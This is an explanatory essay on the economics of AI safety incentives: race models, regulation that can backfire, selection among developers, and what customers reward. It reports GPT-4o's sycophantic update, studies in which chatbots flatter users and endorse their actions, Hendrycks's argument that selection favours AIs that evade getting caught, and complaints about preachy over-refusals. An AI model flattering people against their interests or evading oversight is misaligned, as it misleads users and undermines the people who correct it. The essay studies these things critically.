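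OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, committing to safety controls and audits. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much from going faster. The audits could still lower the risk by increasing safety work.

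All these numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan assumes that developers put half their computing power into research when racing, then calculates how strong competition must be to make them do so, rather than measuring its actual strength. If the full-speed period were shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition would produce that choice.

Some developers say they would slow down if their rivals did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. "I think so," he replied, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine why such companies might keep going. In their model, each of two firms advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology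 is, and disappears once both firms have stopped.

When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other has stopped, they both stop before the technology passes a certain point. If it takes them very long to find out, they may race until there is a disaster. With reasonably fast monitoring they eventually stop, but each has a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

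Whether firms stop also depends on how much they trust each other. If each firm thinks its rival will probably never stop, both race to disaster even though both would prefer to stop together. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster monitoring can make firms more tempted to wait for proof that the rival has stopped, while much faster monitoring makes stopping attractive again. A government that could verify a pause quickly might therefore change developers' conduct without fining anyone.

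Governments may be racing as well. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks, both tend to accelerate. If the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. A government that thinks the advantage of being first exceeds the risks has a reason to reward its own developers for speed, whatever it says about safety.

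### Rewarding safe developers or punishing unsafe ones

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) uses an evolutionary model in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well. Two developers race over many rounds for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer skips them and moves at a higher speed, s. If an unsafe developer wins, there is some chance that a disaster wipes out everything it has gained.

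If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5), the extra speed is worth the danger for developers as a group only if the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/s, or 33 per cent. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival. Over one race against each type of rival, it wins one and a half prizes on average, while a safe developer wins half a prize. Unsafe development therefore tends to spread unless the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but most become unsafe because they copy the winners.

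The rewards and punishments in this model come from other developers. A safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival, perhaps by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it. It can also speed up another safe developer by sharing staff or knowledge. Either choice slows its own development somewhat.

Han and colleagues find that when the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent, punishment usually reduces unsafe development at least as well as reward does. Reward works better when it slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient much more. For example, if a reward reduces the giver's speed by 1.5 units and raises the recipient's by 3, developers who give rewards have the advantage over unsafe ones once the chance of disaster exceeds 44 per cent, instead of 78. These developers remain rare because a safe developer does better by accepting rewards without giving any, but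 they help safe development spread.

The case for rewards is stronger when the danger is small. If the danger is below 33 per cent, powerful punishment that is easy to impose suppresses fast development that would have left the group better off, while rewards do not. Anyone unsure how dangerous the technology is therefore faces a trade-off, because punishment usually works better if the danger is substantial but does more harm if it is slight.

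These thresholds assume that a disaster harms only the unsafe developer. If it also hurt the public, society would want safe development even when the risk of disaster was much lower. The model also leaves out government. *Trust or Check?* (2026) includes official punishment in a model where users decide whether to adopt an AI system and how often to check its work. In that model, strong punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long run, while weak enforcement lets unsafe developers persist or even dominate.

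### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Some rules govern particular uses of AI, such as medical screening, so they apply to the downstream firm that adapts a model for that use rather than to the model's developer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how such a rule can reduce safety.

Their simplest model has one developer and one downstream firm. The developer works first and brings the product to a safety level of β0. The downstream firm can then raise this to a final level, β1. Safer products earn more, so revenue is rβ1. The developer receives a share δ of it, which the two companies agree before either starts work. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so their profits are:

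Developer: δrβ1 − c0β0²

Downstream firm: (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)²

c0 and c1 determine how expensive safety is for each company. If r = 4, δ = 0.5 and c0 = c1 = 1, each company receives 2 for every unit of final safety.

The downstream firm moves last, so the solution starts with its choice. Without any rule, it adds safety until the marginal cost, 2(β1 − β0), reaches the 2 it receives per unit. It therefore adds one unit, whatever level the developer chose. The developer can predict this, so it expects a profit of 2(β0 + 1) − β0², which is highest when β0 is 1. Final safety is 2, and each company earns 3.

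A regulator then requires the downstream firm to reach a safety level of at least 1.9, slightly below the 2 that the market already delivers. The developer can now stop its own safety work, knowing that the downstream firm must make up the difference. Doing all the work leaves the downstream firm with a profit of only 0.19 (3.8 − 1.9²), which is just enough to keep it in the market. The developer earns 3.8 and spends nothing, compared with the 3 it earned before, so it stops its safety work and final safety falls from 2 to 1.9.

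| Minimum safety level | Developer's level, β0 | Final level, β1 | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.9 for the downstream firm | 0 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| 2.5 for the downstream firm | 0.26 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| 2 for the developer, 4 for the downstream firm | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With these numbers, a minimum between 1.5 and 2 that applies only to the downstream firm lowers safety. Below 1.5, the developer would earn less than 3 if it stopped working on safety, so it carries on as before. Above 2, the minimum is higher than the level the market would have delivered, so safety rises. At 2.5, the downstream firm would lose money if it did all the work, so the developer does just enough to keep it from giving up. Above 8, at least one of the two companies would lose money, so there is no product.

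The last row shows that when both companies are regulated, final safety doubles and each company earns more than it did without any rule. They could not achieve this by promising each other to do more, because if the developer brought the product to level 2, the downstream firm could add one unit instead of the promised two and earn 5 instead of 4. The rule makes the promise credible, so both companies might ask for it. Bueno de Mesquita likewise argues that developers may call for industry-wide rules because common limits relieve them of pressure from rivals.

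Laufer and colleagues prove that, whatever the exact numbers, some weak safety minimum for the downstream firm will reduce safety whenever the two companies share the revenue and have costs of this form. The range of minimums that backfire is narrower when the developer's share of the revenue is small. They also found backfiring in simulations where the companies invest in performance as well as safety.

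The example keeps the revenue share at half even after the rule has wiped out most of the downstream firm's profit. A firm that expected this would demand a larger share. Laufer and his co-authors let the firms bargain over the share after the regulator announces the rule, and they still find cases where the rule backfires under several standard ways of dividing the gains.

### Why a second model finds no backfiring

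*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, reaches a different result. Its model has one developer and several competing downstream firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot cuts an agency's costs, but bad legal advice about a cancellation hurts the agency's reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for more safety training data, which makes such mistakes rarer.

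Each downstream firm has a target amount of safety data and buys whatever the developer has not provided. A legal minimum below that target changes nothing. If the minimum is above the target, the firms buy enough data to meet it, and the developer invests at least as much as before. A legal minimum therefore never makes the product less safe, as long as the companies stay in the market.

The difference arises mainly because the two models settle the developer's pay at different times. In the model by Laufer and his co-authors, the companies agree on a revenue share before any safety work begins, so the developer receives the same fraction whoever does the work. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee after the developer has invested, so a developer that did less would leave each customer with a larger bill for data and would have to accept a lower fee. Tsoy attributes the backfiring to the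 earlier model's simpler cost formula and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining.

The developer may still invest too little. Suppose some safety work would save each of ten downstream firms $40,000, or $400,000 in total. If the developer has the same bargaining power as each firm, it can collect only half of these savings, $200,000, through higher fees. If the work costs $300,000, the developer will not do it, even though the industry as a whole would gain $100,000. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the developer more, but each negotiates separately. A subsidy to the developer could help cover the remaining cost.

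Competition among the downstream firms can raise or lower their investment in safety. Each firm has a reason to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because lower accident costs help it compete. But fierce competition also shrinks profits, which can reduce the firms' incentive to invest.

Tsoy's model covers errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, that become steadily less common with more training data. It excludes catastrophic risk and assumes perfect enforcement. The finding is therefore weak evidence about how developers would protect their models against theft or keep them from being used in a major cyberattack. Downstream firms would not bear most of the harm from such events, so they would have little reason to pay the developer to prevent them.

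### Which assumptions data could check

In these models, a signal's effect depends on which companies it reaches. In the race models, a rule that applies to every developer lowers risk more than one developer's restraint does. In the two supply-chain models, the developer's response to a rule on its customers determines whether the rule works as intended. In both, a high enough minimum safety standard raises safety, unless it is so high that companies abandon the product.

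Contracts between developers and downstream firms could help show which of the two supply-chain models fits better. If developers agree on a fixed share of revenue long before they finish their safety work, backfiring is more plausible. If they renegotiate fees when a model becomes safer or less safe, Tsoy's account fits better. A more direct test would track developers after a new rule for downstream firms took effect. If the rule backfired, developers would cut safety work on the models they sell to those firms, relative to the models they sell directly to the public.

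For the race models, researchers could use sales figures to estimate how much a developer gains from releasing a model a few months before its rivals, the advantage that drives the race. Records of how developers divide their computing power could show whether safety gets a smaller share as more competitors enter. Public promises are a poor substitute for these records, since OpenAI's safety team reportedly received far less than the 20 per cent it was promised. Researchers could also measure how long rivals take to learn that a developer has paused, because much in *Racing to Ruin* depends on that delay.

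The chance of catastrophe is much harder to check, because nobody can observe how often the race to AGI ends in catastrophe, but the results depend heavily on it. When Gan lowers the assumed chance at full speed from 75 to 25 per cent, the average share of the gap due to competition falls from 65 to 44 per cent.

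## The selection argument: which developers grow

The selection effect could make the AI systems in use safer even if every developer ignored rewards and penalties. Some developers get more money, computing power, staff and contracts than others. Those developers serve more users and train larger models, so their habits, careful or careless, shape more of the AI that people use. This improves safety only if customers, investors and governments favour the safer developers, intentionally or not.

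### From companies to AI systems

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists can predict how an industry will change without assuming that managers know how to maximise profits. Companies that lose money disappear, so the survivors' methods become normal, whatever their reasons for adopting them. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon, only the travellers on that road are still moving. Moving the petrol to another road would change the pattern of traffic even if no traveller changed route. A government that moves its contracts from one AI developer to another could have a similar effect.

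Alchian concluded that researchers can miss this effect if they only ask companies whether they changed their behaviour. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells a survey that it has not changed its workforce. Companies that use less labour now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the industry still ends up using less labour. Similarly, every developer could truthfully report that a lawsuit had not changed its conduct, even if the lawsuit had changed which systems people use.

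Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies evolutionary reasoning to AI systems rather than to the companies that make them. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems do not need to reproduce to meet these conditions, since a developer that reuses its designs, data and training methods makes each new model resemble the last.

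Hendrycks expects selection to favour less safe systems, because an AI that avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, and so will tend to do better. He accepts that developers have some economic reasons to make models safer, but thinks the demand for performance outweighs them. As evidence, he cites the move from Deep Blue, a 1997 chess program whose rules people could inspect, to more capable systems that even their makers do not fully understand. He also points out that a product can spread just by appearing useful. Customers who cannot observe safety might likewise reward a developer for merely appearing safe.

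Applied to developers, the argument needs them to differ in safety, the differences to last, and the safer ones to grow faster.

### Separating growth from changes in conduct

Biologists use the Price equation to track how the average of a trait changes in a population. It divides a change in average safety into two parts:

change in average safety = Cov(w, s)/w̄ + E(w·Δs)/w̄

Here s is a developer's safety score, w is the factor by which the developer grows, and w̄ is the average of w. Δs is the change in the developer's score, and E means an average across developers, weighted by their initial market shares. Cov(w, s), the covariance, is positive when safer developers tend to grow faster. The first term is the selection effect. The second covers every change developers make to their own safety, for whatever reason, and gives more weight to developers that grew more.

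Suppose the invented developers Alder and Birch again start with half the market each, and have safety scores of 8 and 4, where higher is safer. Alder grows by a factor of 1.5 and Birch by 1.2, so average growth is 1.35. The covariance between growth and safety is 0.3, and dividing it by 1.35 gives a selection effect of 0.22. Average safety rises from 6 to 6.22 because Alder now has 56 per cent of the market.

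If Alder cuts its safety from 8 to 7 while growing, the second term is −0.56 and the average falls to 5.67. A cut of 0.4 points would have been enough to cancel the selection effect. The fastest-growing developer has the most influence on the average, so any loosening of its standards lowers the average the most.

The equation is an accounting identity, so it gives no information about causes. If Alder grew only because it was cheaper, the selection effect would still be 0.22. But the cause affects what happens next. If price was the only reason, Birch could win back the customers it lost by cutting prices and leaving its safety at 4.

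### Whether developers differ, and for how long

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, regularly publishes grades for developers' safety practices. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. A score of 4 is an A and 0 is an F. The table adds scores from the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) for the seven developers in all three editions.

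| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

Developers clearly differ, since two full grades separate Anthropic from xAI in the latest edition. The order at the top has also lasted. Anthropic already came first in the original index of December 2024, with a C against a D+ for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to United Nations University. Scores further down are less stable. DeepSeek's nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half, which suggests that the scores depend on the graders and the available evidence as well as on the developers' conduct.

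The grades also depend heavily on what developers publish, test and promise. They do not certify how safely a model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes.

Selection can only spread qualities that at least one developer already has. If Anthropic took the entire market, the average index score would be 2.66, a C+. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+ on existential safety, the part of the index that covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, so moving customers from one to the other would not improve safety by that measure.

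### What explains Anthropic's growth

It is harder to show that safer developers grow faster, and the evidence comes mostly from one company. Anthropic, which sells itself on safety, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so revenue understates the latest growth in usage.

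Most accounts attribute Anthropic's growth to coding. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) attributes this mainly to adoption by businesses and to Claude Code, the company's coding tool. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, considers Claude Code Anthropic's main protection against competitors and puts Anthropic's share of the business market for AI coding at 54 per cent. At the time of its analysis, Anthropic's best public model scored 69.2 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 58.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

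Inter Capital, an investment firm that promotes Anthropic, also ranks coding first among Claude's selling points and reliability for regulated industries second. It links that reliability to Anthropic's legal structure and published safety research. Safety therefore probably attracts some customers, but even Inter Capital does not present it as the main selling point.

The timing also favours coding as the explanation for Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's safety score hardly changed in the year its revenue rose twelvefold, and its reputation for caution is much older than the boom, so safety alone cannot explain the sudden rise. It could still have contributed if banks or hospitals that had always preferred a cautious supplier started buying only when Claude became good enough. Those customers would not have bought without both caution and capability, so there is no correct way to divide their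 spending between the two.

Even if safety accounted for only a tenth of the $15.6 billion increase, it brought in about $1.6 billion a quarter, more than Anthropic's entire revenue a year earlier. Researchers could estimate the real figure by comparing customers that have strict rules about risk with those that don't. If safety matters, Anthropic should have gained more ground among the first group, even against models of similar ability and price.

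Customers who choose Claude for its coding still use a system from the highest-rated developer, so they raise average safety as the index measures it. But a rival that matches Claude's coding could attract them without matching its safeguards. Governments do not always favour the higher-rated developer either. The Pentagon, for example, replaced Anthropic with other suppliers after their dispute over use restrictions.

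Growth can also change the company that grows. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic, in its share prospectus, plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. According to Mowshowitz, the company also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. A prospectus is partly a sales document, so a company has reason to sound ordinary in it. But if this one reflects how Anthropic will behave, the pursuit of growth may lower the company's safety, as in the example where Alder drops from 8 to 7.

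### A low-rated developer with plenty of money

Elon Musk's xAI, the maker of Grok, has attracted capital despite poor safety grades. In January 2026, a month after the Future of Life Institute gave it a D, xAI announced it had raised $20 billion. By July its grade had fallen to an F, and the institute reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". The Pentagon added Grok to its internal AI portal the following month.

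xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, so it can draw on the resources of a much larger business. Some of SpaceX's income comes from Anthropic, which has reportedly committed to paying it about $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for computing power, according to The State of AI. That is $15 billion a year from the highest-rated developer to the owner of one of the lowest-rated. Customers who choose Anthropic are therefore helping to finance the owner of a rival they did not choose.

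xAI raised a very large sum despite its poor grades, but this does not prove that investors ignore safety. They may have demanded better terms than they would have from a more careful company, or expected xAI to improve.

### Staff who change employers

Researchers who care about safety can leave one developer for another or start their own, as former OpenAI researchers led by Dario and Daniela Amodei did when they founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic raised $124 million that May in a round led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to the private-company research firm Sacra. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI safety team that received far less computing power than it was promised, resigned and joined Anthropic.

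When safety researchers move between developers, they strengthen one developer's safety work and weaken another's. Suppose Alder and Birch each employ 50 safety researchers, and a developer's safety score is the square root of that number, so each extra researcher adds less than the one before. If 20 researchers move from Birch to Alder, Alder's score rises from 7.1 to 8.4 and Birch's falls from 7.1 to 5.5. If the two have equal market shares, the average score, weighted by market share, drops to 6.9. Alder needs 55 per cent of the market to bring the average back to 7.1.

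So researchers who leave a careless developer may make AI less safe overall unless enough customers follow them. But the example leaves out that they may get more done at a company that listens to them. If they start a new company, they also add a competitor, and some of the race models discussed earlier predict that more competitors make a catastrophe more likely.

### Newcomers under less scrutiny

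Public and official scrutiny falls mainly on large developers, which can help less safe developers grow. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company and a newcomer. Each company labels some of its training examples with the answer that performs best and the rest with the safest answer. The two answers differ, so training for safety means giving up some performance.

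Jagadeesan and colleagues calculate how much data a newcomer needs to match an established company's performance. They assume that every user picks the model that performs better, and that a company suffers reputational damage if its model's safety violations exceed a certain limit. The limit is stricter for the established company, partly because regulators pay more attention to developers that use a lot of computing power, and partly because more users will discover more faults.

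The newcomer needs only a finite amount of data to catch up, even if the established company has unlimited data, because more data cannot recover the performance that company loses under the stricter limit. If the established company has little data, the newcomer needs about as much. In a middle range, using a value taken from real language models, the amount the newcomer needs grows roughly as the 0.75 power of the established company's data. If the established company collects 16 times as much, the newcomer needs only about 8 times as much. Beyond that range, further data gives the established company almost no extra protection.

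Holding newcomers to nearly the same limit as the established company makes entry much harder. A looser limit gives the newcomer a performance advantage when both companies have plenty of data. Halving that advantage multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8, or by about 15 if the advantage was already small.

Jagadeesan and colleagues note that closer scrutiny of dominant companies can encourage competition but also lead to "a race to the bottom for safety". In such a race, a newcomer attracts users because it is less safe, so the covariance between safety and growth in the Price equation is negative. The Illinois audit requirement could create this kind of gap in scrutiny because it exempts smaller developers.

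The July 2026 grades only partly fit this account. The three lowest-scoring developers, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023, but Anthropic outscores both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are older. The model also assumes that no user would accept slightly worse performance for more safety, and it does not cover what happens once the newcomer grows large enough to attract scrutiny.

### How much selection can achieve

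Alchian warned that lasting success can be luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, each with one player who had led the whole time by chance. A company's long run of success is hard to interpret without knowing how many others started and failed. The index covers only nine developers, so one well-timed model could determine whether growth and safety appear to go together.

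AI developers can survive years of losses, whereas in Alchian's account companies that lose money disappear. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, but Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Google and Meta can fund AI from their other businesses, and governments such as South Korea's are funding national developers. Investors' expectations and political priorities thus sustain developers that could not survive on their current profits, and a careless developer with a rich backer may never be forced out of the market.

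Rivals also copy one another. Alchian treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. In his account, companies that cannot tell why a competitor succeeded copy whatever successful companies have in common. Developers that credit Anthropic's growth to Claude Code will build coding tools, while any that credit its safety research have a reason to do more of their own. Copying reduces the differences that selection depends on, but it can also spread a safeguard through the industry even if no customers switch developers. Developers can also copy one another's retreats from safety commitments. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

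Developers can change their policies much faster than large customers can change suppliers. If Anthropic and OpenAI split a market equally and every OpenAI customer switched to Anthropic, the average of their July 2026 scores, weighted by market share, would rise by 0.19, from 2.47 to 2.66. Meta's score rose by 0.22 in the seven months to July 2026, and xAI's fell by 0.52. Some of that movement may come from the grading, but changes of this size could easily outweigh a gradual shift in market share between the leading developers. Selection would have a larger effect if customers moved between developers at opposite ends of the table, such as from xAI to Anthropic, whose score is two points higher.

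## What customers and investors reward

Safety measures can protect the buyer of an AI system or people who had no part in the purchase. A law firm that uses a chatbot wants it to cite real cases and keep client files private, so it has a reason to pay more for a model that does both. The same firm gains almost nothing if the developer also stops strangers from using the model to plan cyberattacks. Customers and investors may therefore reward safety that protects buyers far more than safety that protects other people.

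Nick Reese, a former technology policy director at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggests in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the AI industry could adopt the airlines' definition of success, which is arriving on time without a crash. Airline passengers insist on that standard because a crash would harm them, but an AI system may harm people who have never used it.

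### How user ratings made ChatGPT more flattering

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledges that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional dependence.

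Users' ratings helped produce the problem. In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

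A small increase in the weight that training gives to users' clicks can make a model more flattering, even if nobody at the company has decided that it should be. In an invented example, the main training signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while clicks give them 5 and 9. If clicks make up 20 per cent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training makes the model more flattering.

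User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy, and the model did well on its other tests. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI says it chose to rely on these results over the testers' impressions, and that this was "the wrong call".

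The company finished the release on Friday, April 25, and spent two days monitoring how people used the model and what they said about it. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Customers' reactions had contributed to the mistake, because their quick clicks on single answers favoured flattery. Their reactions also helped correct it, because wider use over the weekend exposed the drawbacks of that flattery.

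OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials went well. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These changes to safety choices followed a signal, although the only detailed account of them comes from the company that made the mistake.

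### The protest over GPT-4o's removal

Four months later, in August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from consumer accounts without notice (Willison, 2025). This angered users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Subscribers began cancelling, and within days OpenAI had restored the model for paying customers, according to Ticong's (2025) *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

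Many of the protesters valued the model for its company. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week GPT-4o went offline. More than 33 per cent of the posts described the model as more than a tool, and 22 per cent described it as a companion, the Free Press Journal reports. People who post about losing a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users, so these percentages do not describe ChatGPT's customers in general.

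The protesters wanted the version of GPT-4o that remained after OpenAI withdrew the April update. Critics considered that version dangerously sycophantic too, according to Small (2026). OpenAI attributes the protest to users who needed more time to switch and who preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI (2026) says that feedback "directly shaped" two later models, and customers can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is.

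OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, even though more than 21,000 people had signed a petition to keep it. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the demand, because only paying customers had been able to choose it since August. Small notes that several wrongful-death lawsuits mentioned the model, but OpenAI did not give them as a reason. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some users responded by trying to build their own versions. A developer that withdraws a product for safety reasons may lose customers without ending the behaviour it was worried about.

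Consumers got GPT-4o back within days by cancelling subscriptions, much faster than a lawsuit or a new law could have forced a change. They were defending a product they enjoyed, but consumers sometimes also use this power over harm to other people, as when some left ChatGPT in February 2026 over OpenAI's dealings with the Pentagon.

### Experiments on whether people prefer flattery

People tend to say they want honest AI. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Experiments that let people use different systems have produced different results.

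*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where online readers had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering AI 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

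The flattery also affected people outside the conversation. In the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, 50 per cent of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had not. The person who doesn't get an apology suffers a small-scale external harm and has no say in which chatbot the user prefers.

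These figures probably exaggerate how much people prefer flattery to balanced advice. The live experiment compared a flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Few people would enjoy the second chatbot, and the experiment had no neutral one for comparison.

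*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the chatbot that agreed, compared with the third or so expected if style had made no difference. People who chose the agreeable chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

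So a developer that sold only the agreeable version would please the largest group, but the other two would still have a market. Participants did not have to pay for the chatbot they preferred, so the experiment cannot show how much money a developer would lose by making its chatbot less agreeable.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether people tire of flattery in a three-week study of 1,364 people. They assigned most participants to talk regularly with one of three chatbots about personal matters. Those with the agreeable chatbot consistently found it more helpful than the other groups found theirs, and increasingly felt that it understood them. They also became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for those with the impartial chatbot. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction may not solve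 the problem, at least if "long-term" means a few weeks, because people can keep liking a product that does them mild harm.

Naveed and Fain tested how much flattery users want. They made four versions of one OpenAI model. They told one to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, gave another no special instructions, and told the other two to flatter the user, one mildly and one strongly. They ran each version through standard tests, then had 200 people each discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one version. The last two columns of the table show how much higher people rated each version than the one told to prioritize accuracy, on five-point scales.

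| Version | Still correct after repeated challenges | Told both sides of one quarrel they were not at fault | Respect, compared with the accurate version | Satisfaction, compared with the accurate version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 82% | 19% | – | – |
| Default | 60% | 25% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 45% | 41% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 9% | 63% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

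Users liked the accurate version least, but they did not like the flattering versions significantly more than the default. The default was already quite agreeable. On questions with two possible answers, it sided with the user's stated view 72 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for a neutral model. Making this model more candid would lose its developer some approval, while making it more flattering would gain little and make it much less accurate. However, with only about 50 people using each version, the study could have missed small differences.

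Naveed and Fain caution that the accurate version may have scored badly because of its tone rather than its disagreement. The other experiments suggest that agreement itself matters. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three chatbots the same instructions on tone, and most people still chose the agreeable one. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether replies were warm or machine-like, and warmth had little effect on how people rated them. If people are drawn to agreement itself, developers cannot satisfy everyone just by wording unwelcome answers more kindly.

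Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Pressure from users across the whole industry could explain this, but similar training methods could produce the same result without any pressure from sales. Customers may not realise they are rewarding flattery, since participants often described the flattering AI as objective or fair.

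### What business customers want

Businesses have a stronger interest than most consumers in some kinds of safety. If a bank's chatbot gives bad advice or leaks account details, the bank can lose customers and face legal claims. The privacy safeguards that Anthropic added for businesses in September 2026 appealed to these concerns.

Business customers can also discourage developers from protecting other people. A drug company gains nothing from a safeguard against biological weapons, which occasionally blocks its legitimate questions. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce such false alarms, and OpenAI has promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses" because users complained about them. Removing false alarms makes nobody less safe, but customers have little reason to care whether a developer also stops blocking dangerous requests.

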